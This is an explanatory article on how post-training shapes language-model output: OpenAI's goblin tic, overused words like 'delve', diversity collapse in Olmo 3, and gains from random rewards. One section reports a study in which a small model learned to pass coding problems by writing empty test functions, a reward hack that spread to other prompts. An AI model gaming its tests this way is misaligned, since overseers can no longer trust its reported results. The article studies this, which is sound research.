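After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check those words too. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI does not state the absolute rates, so both words may still have been rare. An increase from 4 to 11 mentions per million responses, for example, is also a 175% rise. The company was not especially alarmed at the time, and it says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

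With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger rise. This time the company found that the goblins clustered among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT then offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the ChatGPT average:

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

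All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 = 78

On average, a Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response. The absolute rate is missing, but this ratio limits how high it could be for the other responses. If we count each response at most once, only about one in 78 of them would mention a goblin even if every Nerdy response did.

The Nerdy setting's system prompt explains some of this gap without any reward. It instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Such a prompt makes whimsical metaphors more likely in any model, although the published parts do not mention creatures. OpenAI suspected its training because goblins had become more common from one release to the next.

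### What the Nerdy reward favoured

OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither. Among the several reward signals, the one for the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

Comparing outputs from the same task rules out the possibility that goblins just happened to turn up in tasks with high scores. But outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and that playfulness may have raised their scores. A cleaner test, which OpenAI does not report, would swap "goblin" for a neutral word in otherwise identical outputs and score both versions.

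The distinction hardly matters for explaining why goblins became more common. Training raises the probability of whole outputs, so a word becomes more common if it often appears in outputs that score well. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because a reward for playfulness in general could amplify some other tic once the goblins were gone.

The 76.2% figure also counts a tiny lead in score the same as a large one, though a tiny lead might have been enough if beta was small.

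It is still unclear why the reward favoured creatures. OpenAI writes only that it rewarded them "unknowingly". Mother Jones attributes the scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI does not say in its post whether people or a model produced them. The model must also have mentioned goblins before the reward could favour them, and nobody has shown where those first mentions came from.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

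OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that mentions of goblins and gremlins rose over the course of training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. In theory, the reward should have changed nothing when the prompt was absent. Each prompt has its own tilted distribution, and if a reward treats all replies to a prompt alike, the optimum for that prompt is the reference model.

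A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so changing its replies to one prompt can affect its replies to others, contrary to what the theory assumes. The model also turns scores into probabilities with an exponential, so adding one point to the score of "goblin" multiplies a small probability by about 2.7 in any context, whether from 1% to 2.7% or from 0.01% to 0.027%. We would expect equal proportional growth if training had raised the word's score everywhere rather than only under the Nerdy prompt. This is an inference from the growth rates, because OpenAI published nothing about the model's internal workings.

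If both rates grow by the same factor, the ratio between them stays the same. The 78-fold gap therefore probably came mostly from the prompt or from earlier training, rather than from the reward training that OpenAI tracked. The comparison is rough, because the gap was measured in public use of ChatGPT and the growth rates were measured in training samples.

The Nerdy reward can explain why goblins became more common where it applied, but they also became more common in a condition without it. This complicates the claim that a reward's design determines which outputs a model favours.

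A controlled experiment also shows that behavior rewarded under one system prompt can spread to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on coding problems with a loophole. The model could write its own test function, and an empty one earned the same reward as a correct solution. During training, the system prompt described the model as an expert Python programmer. Before training, the model never submitted wrong solutions with fake tests. Afterwards, it did so for 49.8% of problems under the training prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt with an instruction not to exploit the reward.

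However, a programmer prompt is a fairly ordinary context for a coding problem, so the result doesn't show that a reward's effects would spread as easily from an eccentric persona.

### The feedback loop

OpenAI also describes a second way for the habit to spread, in five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more common in rollouts, the outputs that the model writes during training.
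4. Developers use some of these rollouts as example replies for SFT.
5. The model learns to imitate the examples, so it uses the word even more readily.

The next round of reward training starts from a model that already uses the word more often. Suppose goblins appear in 0.1% of outputs and the reward multiplies their odds by 5, raising their share to 0.5%. If the next model learns from a fair sample of those outputs, it starts at 0.5%, and the same reward raises that to 2.4%. A third round raises it to 11%. Without the reused outputs, each model would start at 0.1% and finish at 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a reward of constant strength can make a habit grow with every release.

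Reusing outputs can also make a habit appear without the prompt that produced it. If developers save a Nerdy reply without the Nerdy prompt, SFT teaches the model to write that way by default, much as context distillation does on purpose. OpenAI does not say whether it kept the prompts.

OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The reused data could therefore have carried the habit. But OpenAI doesn't say what share of the data contained these words or report a training run without them, so we can't tell from its evidence how much of the spread came from the reward and how much from the reused outputs.

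### Teaching small models to say "goblin"

Zhao and colleagues studied the reused-data route separately. They told Qwen3-4B to mention a goblin in every answer and gave it thousands of varied requests. They then replaced that instruction with a different system prompt, fine-tuned small models on the answers, and counted mentions of goblins under other system prompts.

How far the goblin habit spread to other prompts depended heavily on the training prompt. When Qwen3-4B was trained with "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a gap of 16.6 percentage points. When it was trained with the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit spread much less, and the gap was 61.9 points.

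What the model had learned earlier also made a large difference:

| Goblin training | Goblins under the persona prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

On its own, training under a persona prompt barely affected the model's responses under other prompts. After the model had learned the habit with no system prompt, the same persona training raised the habit's rate under the other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, goblins in general SFT data would have made the effects of any later training on the Nerdy personality spread further. The two routes would then reinforce each other, and dividing the effect between them would make little sense.

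Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences its replies under every prompt, so training that changes this default also changes replies under other prompts. To test this, they measured how far each training prompt moved the model's internal representations from their default state. Across 15 prompts and four habits, habits tended to spread less when the training prompt moved the representations farther, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B.

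These goblin experiments all used SFT on small models, and every training example contained a goblin. Goblins were presumably much rarer in OpenAI's data, and a reward pushes a model toward a particular word less strongly than a direct example does.

### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data.

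GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses are left out. This is the clearest sign that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy setting.

Employees spotted the problem when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, the instruction appeared twice in a prompt OpenAI had posted on GitHub. The instruction works only while it is in the prompt. OpenAI also published a command that deletes it, for users who want the creatures back.

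Filtering works only on words that somebody has noticed. Zhao and colleagues tried a more general method, which penalises the model during training if what it writes without a system prompt changes. When they trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. Mentions under the training prompt stayed high, at 61.0%.

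In the coding experiment, the penalty reduced cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested. Accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 44.2%, close to the 45.4% it reached without the penalty. A standard KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so small differences mean little.

### "Delve" and other overused words

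Goblins are easy to notice because few people expect them in an answer about ovens. Language models also overuse more ordinary words, and researchers have tried to find out whether human feedback causes this.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for words that had spiked between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious cause. They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Twenty-one of the words that had spiked were also more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. One of them, "delves", had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in PubMed.

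Juzek and Ward found the words were much less common in Wikipedia, news text and the other possible sources of training data they checked. They also found no evidence that the words were especially common in any national variety of English, which counts against a popular theory that ChatGPT picked up "delve" from Nigerian labellers.

A comparison of two Llama 2 models suggested that post-training was the cause. ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly harder for the base model to predict than human ones, but easier for the chat version. However, ChatGPT's writing differs from human writing in much more than the 21 words, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. When 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without the words, the overall result was inconclusive. They tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with AI.

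In a follow-up study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B complete nearly 10,000 half-finished abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's output and 51.4 times per million in the tuned model's. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 and 124.9 times per million. The comparison for "nuanced" is shaky because 0.6 per million in a sample of 2.3 million words is only one or two occurrences.

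Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer the overused words. They had the tuned model write many versions of the same abstracts, and selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people from Africa, Asia and elsewhere to resemble the workforce that often labels data for AI companies. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time.

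The evidence for this is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they report it as highly significant. Their main test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but the significance they report for it comes from comparing the average with zero rather than 50%. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors from 50%, a difference that could easily be chance.

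Even if the preference is real, it may be too small to explain the overuse. At a beta of 0.1, a 52.4% win rate would multiply the odds of a wordy abstract by only 2.6, whereas "underscore" became 29 times as common. Participants also didn't show the preference for "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. When the high-scoring version of a pair contained it, they chose that version only 46.6% of the time.

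A smaller beta would amplify the preference more, and earlier labellers may have liked "nuanced" before people associated it with AI. SFT is another possible cause, because the tuned Llama had also been through it. Juzek and Ward consider this unlikely, since nobody has linked instruction tuning to overused words. But OpenAI's feedback loop suggests how SFT could cause the overuse, if the example replies came from a model that already overused those words.

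## Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

In the goblin case, a single word became too common. Post-training can also narrow a model's writing as a whole, until sixteen replies to the same prompt say much the same thing. When the narrowing is marked, researchers call it diversity collapse or mode collapse. It makes a model less useful to anyone who wants a range of story ideas. It also weakens the common method of improving accuracy by sampling many solutions and taking the most frequent answer.

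The developers of Olmo 3 published its intermediate versions, so researchers can check which stage of training causes the collapse in variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used the 7-billion-parameter versions to measure how much variety remained after each stage.

### Three routes from one base model

Olmo 3's developers trained the same base model in three ways.

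- **Think** writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data were about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs followed, and then RLVR on about 105,000 prompts.
- **Instruct** answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its SFT began from the Think model that had just finished SFT. The 2.2 million examples came from a wider range of sources, including three GPT models, and left out the reasoning.
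- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and DPO, and reward training began from the base model. It has six versions, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general set of tasks. Two of the six trained for longer than the others.

The reward training had no KL penalty.

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the model on 15 tasks, which covered summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, fiction and contested opinions. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. They removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring anything, so the results cover only the final answers. The low temperature explains little of what they found, since lowering it from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced the base model's variety by only 11%.

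### Measuring variety

The branching factor counts tokens, whereas Karouzos and colleagues' main measure compares meanings. A separate model converts each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and replies with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings, cos(a, b), is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Semantic diversity is

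D = 1 − average of cos(a, b) over all pairs of replies

With 16 replies there are 120 pairs.

A related measure, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of different replies. If the replies fall into groups, identical within each group and unrelated between groups, the score is the exponential of the entropy of the groups' shares. Two groups of eight give a score of 2, while fifteen identical replies and one unrelated reply give 1.26. Real replies don't divide this neatly, so the calculation uses the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between replies.

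Karouzos and colleagues also counted distinct word sequences and used a classifier to judge whether replies contradicted one another. The measures can disagree badly. When writing stories, the base model had a word-sequence score of 0.23 and a semantic diversity of 0.54, while the finished Think model had scores of 0.80 and 0.20. The Think model's phrasing varied more, but its stories were more alike, and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The base model's low word-sequence score may come partly from repeating itself, which base models often do in long texts.

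### The losses at each stage

The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| | SFT | DPO | Reward training | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In Think, nearly all of the loss of variety came from SFT, before training used any reward or preference data, so the design of the later rewards can't explain that drop.

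Instruct's SFT, the second round, started from a Think model with only 38% of the base model's variety and raised that to 62%. The 38% loss in the Instruct row is the remaining gap from the base model. DPO then had more variety to remove than it did in Think.

The same method of reward training also had opposite effects on the two models, slightly increasing the variety of Think's answers and slightly reducing the variety of Instruct's. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, DPO restored 21% of the base model's variety to Instruct, and reward training then removed 37%.

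Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine when a model loses its variety, but not how much remains at the end, because Think and Instruct finish at similar levels. Two models are limited evidence for this conclusion, especially since one began as a copy of the other.

The reasoning that Think writes before each answer might have made its answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. They report that variety never recovered, which roughly matches their scores for most tasks, but not for summaries. On Reddit posts, semantic diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and on CNN and Daily Mail articles it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. However, an automated judge preferred the Reddit summaries to reference summaries only 12.5% of the time, down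 from 38.2%, so some of the regained variety probably came from worse writing.

### How much of the loss was wrong answers

When a model stops making mistakes, its replies become less varied, because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this harmless loss of variety from other losses, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, first over all replies and then over only the correct ones.

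On GSM8K, diversity over all replies fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think, a drop of 0.121. Among correct replies, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. About 70% of the loss therefore also occurs among correct replies, and we can attribute the other 30% to the removal of wrong ones.

The same calculation for the finished Think and Instruct models gives these shares for the removal of wrong answers:

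| Task | Share of the loss |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 5 to 9% |
| MATH, algebra | 29 to 30% |
| GSM8K | 30 to 35% |
| MATH, geometry | 29 to 40% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 35 to 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs, Instruct only) | about 90% |

These figures come from the paper's published scores and differ somewhat from the percentages in its text. The largest mismatch is on MBPP, where the text describes 38% of the loss as real narrowing, but the scores imply 62 to 65%. The 38% is probably the share for wrong answers, reported here by mistake.

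One weakness of the calculation is that the base model's correct answers come mostly from problems that are easy for it, while the trained models' correct answers also cover harder ones. On HumanEval, the base model solved so few problems that the comparison may be of little use.

When a model's correct answers become less varied, it gains less from voting, which means taking the most common of several answers. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%. Think gained only 0.4 points, partly because it was already right 93% of the time. The RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model without its reasoning make a fairer comparison, because both were right about 49% of the time on algebra. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting added 15 points to its accuracy, compared with 7 for the Think model. On TruthfulQA,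 which asks about popular misconceptions, voting mostly lowered accuracy, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

### Narrow examples

The simplest explanation for Think's loss of variety is that SFT trains a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples, and text from two teachers is less varied than text from the internet. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to use more teachers with different training. Instruct's results support this advice, because its variety rose during SFT with the same method and examples from more sources. But the Instruct data also differed in other ways, such as having no reasoning, and nobody retrained Olmo 3 with only the number of teachers changed.

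If SFT copies the variety of its examples, it should also be able to widen a model, or to narrow one that is too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this. They measured how often two independent replies to a prompt would match, which for a distribution p is

C(p) = Σ p(y)²

For the poem model's 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, C is 0.46, about the same as for 2.2 equally likely replies. The ratio R is the model's C divided by the C of the people or texts it should resemble. An R above 1 means the model is too repetitive, and an R below 1 means it is too varied.

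Skobelev and colleagues show that, averaged over many training runs on different samples of data,

R = 1 + (variance + squared bias + 2 × Σ p(y) b(y)) / C(p)

Here p is the target, b is the average error in each probability, and the variance measures how much the result changes from run to run. The first two terms can only make a model more repetitive, but the third can be positive or negative. Suppose 90% of people answer yes to a survey question and 10% answer no, but every training run produces a model that says yes 60% of the time. The variance is zero, the squared bias is 0.18 and the third term is −0.48. C(p) is 0.82, so R is 0.63 and the model is too varied.

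The gap between the two values of C is provably at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. If that divergence is at most 0.01 nats, the two values differ by no more than 0.1.

In experiments with artificial languages, small models trained on limited data were too repetitive in some cases and too varied in others. Skobelev and colleagues also fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models that had already been instruction-tuned. Before this further training, three of the four were too repetitive on survey questions, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. With enough human examples, SFT moved the ratios toward 1, whether they started above or below it.

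So post-training doesn't always leave a model too narrow. These results also suggest that Think's narrowness came from its training examples rather than from SFT itself. However, the models here were smaller than Olmo 3 and learned from people instead of other models.

### A preference for familiar text

People tend to like what is familiar and easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this habit gets into preference data and narrows the models trained on it. They call it typicality bias, and model the reward as

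r(y) = u(y) + alpha × log p(y) + noise

where u is how good the reply really is, p is the base model's probability for it, and alpha is the strength of the bias. The base model serves as a measure of how typical a text is, because it learned from a huge amount of ordinary writing.

The estimate of alpha uses 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, so any difference in helpfulness had to come from something other than correctness. Alpha was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

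Putting this reward into the formula for the tilted distribution gives

t(y) ∝ p(y)^gamma × exp(u(y) / beta), where gamma = 1 + alpha / beta

Any positive alpha makes gamma larger than 1. Raising the probabilities of equally good replies to the power gamma then favours the ones that were already common, just as lowering the temperature would. Suppose the poem model's three replies are equally good. With alpha at 0.57 and beta at 1, gamma is 1.57 and the probabilities change from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04. Lowering beta to 0.1 raises gamma to 6.7, and the model gives the blunt reply 99% of the time.

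These figures probably exaggerate the effect on real replies. Zhang and colleagues estimated alpha from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a 100-token reply, that is 100 times the average, so the matching alpha is 0.0057. At a beta of 0.1, gamma is then only 1.057, which changes a ratio of 3 to 1 into 3.2 to 1. The effect could still matter, because the probabilities of long replies can differ by far more than 3 to 1, but it is much weaker than a gamma of 6.7 would produce.

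Raters may also have had good reasons for their choices. Matching the pairs on correctness alone doesn't rule this out, because one of two equally correct replies can still be clumsy or confusing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that improbable text is often defective, and that quality drops at both extremes of probability.

Typicality bias also fits the timing of Olmo 3's losses poorly. Preference data enter at DPO, where Think lost only 4%. Instruct lost 23% there, but a GPT model judged some of its preference pairs, and human ratings don't appear to have been the main source. Zhang and colleagues' own test of Tülu 3 70B on writing poems has a similar pattern. The diversity score dropped from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so more than two thirds of the loss came before any preference training.

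### Equal rewards and old ratios

The objective of reward training can also keep variety low or reduce it further, even if the raters have no bias. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that two replies with the same reward keep their old probability ratio in the tilted distribution, whatever the value of beta. Such ties are common in RLVR, where every correct answer earns the same reward.

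Suppose balanced and gushing replies to the poem both get a reward of 1, blunt ones get 0, and the reference model gives balanced replies three times as often as gushing ones.

| | Blunt | Balanced | Gushing | Balanced to gushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 to 1 |
| Optimum at beta 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 3 to 1 |
| Optimum at beta 0.1 | under 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 to 1 |

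Lowering beta removes the blunt replies but doesn't change the share of gushing replies among the rest. If the reference model had been a million times more likely to give a balanced reply than a gushing one, the trained model would be too, and gushing replies would almost never appear.

When rewards differ even slightly, a small beta reduces variety further. GX-Chen and colleagues give a beta of 0.001 as an example of weak regularisation. At that value, a reward lead of 0.01 is enough to make the optimum effectively a single reply.

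Some researchers, including Karouzos and colleagues, suggest reversing the order of the distributions in the penalty. As in context distillation, the reversed order, KL(p ‖ q), heavily penalises the trained model q for dropping replies that the reference model p would give. But a little calculus gives the optimum for the reversed penalty as

q(y) = beta × p(y) / (λ − r(y))

with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Two replies with the same reward have the same denominator, so they again keep their old ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise warn that reversing the penalty doesn't automatically produce variety.

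### Why RL-Zero stayed varied

RL-Zero seems to contradict this theory. It has no KL penalty, so beta is effectively zero and the optimum should be highly concentrated, but the RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety.

The theory predicts less concentration here than it first appears to, which is part of the answer. As beta approaches zero with a pass-or-fail reward, the tilted distribution becomes the reference distribution with the wrong answers removed. The correct answers keep the same probabilities relative to each other, so a model that starts with varied correct answers should finish with them. RL-Zero started from the varied base model, while Think and Instruct began reward training after losing most of their variety.

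When beta is exactly zero, any mixture of correct answers earns the full reward, so the training process decides which mixture a model reaches. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) tested GRPO, a relative of the method used for Olmo 3, on a toy navigation task with four equally good areas to reach. After training, the model put all of its probability on one area.

RL-Zero also seems to have stopped far from its optimum. The base model solved 94.8% of GSM8K problems at least once in 16 tries. A model at the optimum for such problems would solve nearly all of them on every try. The RL-Zero models were right on 49.8 to 61.0% of single tries, compared with 56.0% for the base model. Because training hardly changed how often the models were right, it had little opportunity to narrow their answers.

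Many of the 15 tasks had no reward. For example, no RL-Zero model was rewarded for writing fiction. On average, these models' stories were as varied as the base model's, and a judge preferred them about half the time. Including such tasks in the average may understate how much variety reward training removes on the tasks it rewards.

Reward training did take effect in one of the code models, whose longer-trained version solved about 66% of HumanEval problems, while the base model solved fewer than 20%. The trained model's semantic diversity was slightly higher than the base model's over all replies (0.439 against 0.411) but much lower among correct replies (0.071 against 0.123). The drop among correct replies looks like the predicted concentration, though the base model's score there again comes from the few problems it could solve.

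The type of reward may also matter. Karouzos and colleagues report that the model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while the first code model kept 88%. They suggest that more specific rewards cause more narrowing, but their detailed scores make this less convincing. The 99% depends on a single task, CRUXEval, where that model's variety doubled. Without that task, the average is about 93%. The code model that trained for longer was also more varied than the first on all eight tasks that either have no single right answer or involve following instructions, although under their theory we would expect it to be less varied.

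RL-Zero's starting point and how little it moved from there explain its variety better than the absence of a KL penalty does. Karouzos and colleagues list that absence among the changes that could preserve variety, but Instruct's reward training had no KL penalty either, and Instruct became narrower.

### Paying extra for rare answers

If equal rewards preserve an old imbalance, developers can correct it with unequal ones. GX-Chen and colleagues ask what rewards would make two replies equally likely in the tilted distribution. Setting p(a) × exp(r(a)/beta) equal to p(b) × exp(r(b)/beta) and taking logarithms gives

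r(b) − r(a) = beta × ( log p(a) − log p(b) )

Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), builds this condition into training:

1. The model writes a batch of replies and the usual reward scores them.
2. The software picks out the replies that count as good.
3. Among these, it chooses one that the reference model finds likely, called the anchor.
4. It raises the reward of the other good replies to r(anchor) + beta × ( log p(anchor) − log p(y) ), so rarer replies get a larger bonus.
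5. All other replies keep their original reward, and training continues as usual.

In the poem example, the balanced reply is the anchor, with a reward of 1 and a reference probability of 0.30. The gushing reply is a third as likely, so its reward becomes 1 + beta × log 3. At a beta of 1, this is 2.10, and the optimum is 27% blunt, 37% balanced and 37% gushing. At a beta of 0.1, it is only 1.11, but that is enough to split the probability equally between balanced and gushing replies, with almost none for blunt ones.

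GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased variety without reducing quality, both in language models and in a molecule-design model. It worked with either a forward or a reverse KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, with a similar aim. The KL term then no longer has to prevent collapse, so a developer can use it only to set how close the model stays to its reference.

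MARA depends heavily on the judgement of which replies are good. If the judge wrongly accepts a strange reply that is a million times less likely than the anchor under the reference model, the reply gets a bonus of 13.8 times beta, and the optimal policy produces it as often as the anchor. MARA also equalizes probability across distinct accepted texts rather than ideas, so an idea with more possible wordings gets a larger share. The bonus can only help replies that the model writes during training, so a correct answer that never appears there stays rare.

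### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no training. Instead of asking the model for one joke about coffee, the user asks for, say, five, with a probability for each. They reason that a narrowed model gives its most typical answer, which is one particular joke for "tell me a joke" but a range of jokes for a request for a distribution.

They tested this on poems, stories and jokes with models from several companies, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. It produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of direct requests, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. In Tülu 3 after DPO, it kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity in poems, whereas direct requests kept less than a quarter. This counts against Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at the time of use cannot fix the collapse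 on their own. Removing the reasoning was the only such change they tested.

The gain may come mostly from asking for several answers, with or without probabilities. Within a list, the model can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them, which it can't do when each request starts afresh. Zhang and colleagues had people rate how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar:

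| | One at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list accounts for nearly all of the improvement. For poems and stories, the probabilities seem to add something.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no such benefit on questions with many valid answers. It compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with one that asks the model to generate all the answers it can. After 100 answers, the plain prompt had covered 92.4% of the possibilities with Llama 8B and 92.8% with GPT-4o, compared with 89.3% and 77.6% for verbalized sampling. The gap was smaller after 1,000 answers, but the plain prompt stayed ahead. Neither prompt directly asks for one answer, so the comparison doesn't contradict verbalized sampling's large gains over prompts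 that do.

Verbalized sampling can also lower the quality of individual replies, especially in smaller models, and the model has to write five stories for a user who may want one. The probabilities it states are just generated text, but they can still be informative. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, the stated probabilities, averaged over ten attempts, were only 0.12 nats from the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text. Direct requests kept producing California and Texas.

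More varied output is also useful for training other models. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 mathematics problems using several prompting methods, then fine-tuned three small models on each set. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered the small models' average score on three tests from 32.8% to 30.6%. Training on problems requested in lists raised it to 34.3%, and training on problems from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%.

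## When random rewards still change a model

In 2025, one widely used model improved at mathematics almost as much with random rewards as with rewards for correct answers. This was unexpected because, if a reward's design decides which outputs a model favours, a reward that ignores what the model writes shouldn't push it in any particular direction.

### Five rewards for one model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba built for mathematics. They used GRPO with no KL penalty. The model wrote 16 replies to each problem, and each reply earned 1 or 0 under one of five rules:

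- Correct: the final answer matches the known solution.
- Majority: it matches the most common of 64 answers that the model gave before training.
- Format: the reply puts something in an answer box, as the prompt asks, whether or not it is right.
- Incorrect: the final answer matches the majority answer, and training uses only problems where that answer is wrong.
- Random: every reply has a 50% chance of earning the reward.

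The table gives scores on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, and the share of replies that contained Python code:

| | Score at step 150 | Score at step 300 | Replies with code at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4% | 49.4% | 65% |
| Correct | 78.2% | 78.5% | 47% |
| Majority | 76.4% | 76.5% | 72% |
| Format | 71.4% | 63.2% | 93% |
| Incorrect | 73.6% | 73.5% | 86% |
| Random | 65.0% | 70.8% | 82% |

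The incorrect reward still carries some information, because many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones and a reply has to state a clear answer to match one. The random reward carries no information about the reply. Giving each reply a 70%, 30% or even 0.1% chance of a reward also produced large gains, at different speeds. A chance of zero changed nothing, because every reply then gets the same reward and GRPO learns only from differences between rewards.

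The tilted distribution does not predict these gains. A random reward favours no reply on average, so the optimum with a KL penalty is the reference model, and without the penalty every model has the same expected reward. Qwen's gains must therefore have come from the training procedure.

### How clipping could favour old habits

GRPO converts each reply's reward into an advantage:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

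Training raises the probability of tokens in replies with a positive advantage and lowers it in replies with a negative one. When rewards are random, a correct reply is as likely to be penalized as rewarded, so rewarding some correct replies by chance doesn't explain why the model improves. Because each reply's average advantage is zero, the increases and decreases in probability should cancel.

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping upsets this balance. The software makes several updates from each batch of replies. To keep them small, it tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the reply, and maximises

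min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With a positive advantage, the push stops once the ratio passes 1.2. With a negative one, it stops below 0.8. Under random rewards, the pushes cancel inside the range. Above 1.2, only the downward pushes remain, and below 0.8, only the upward ones.

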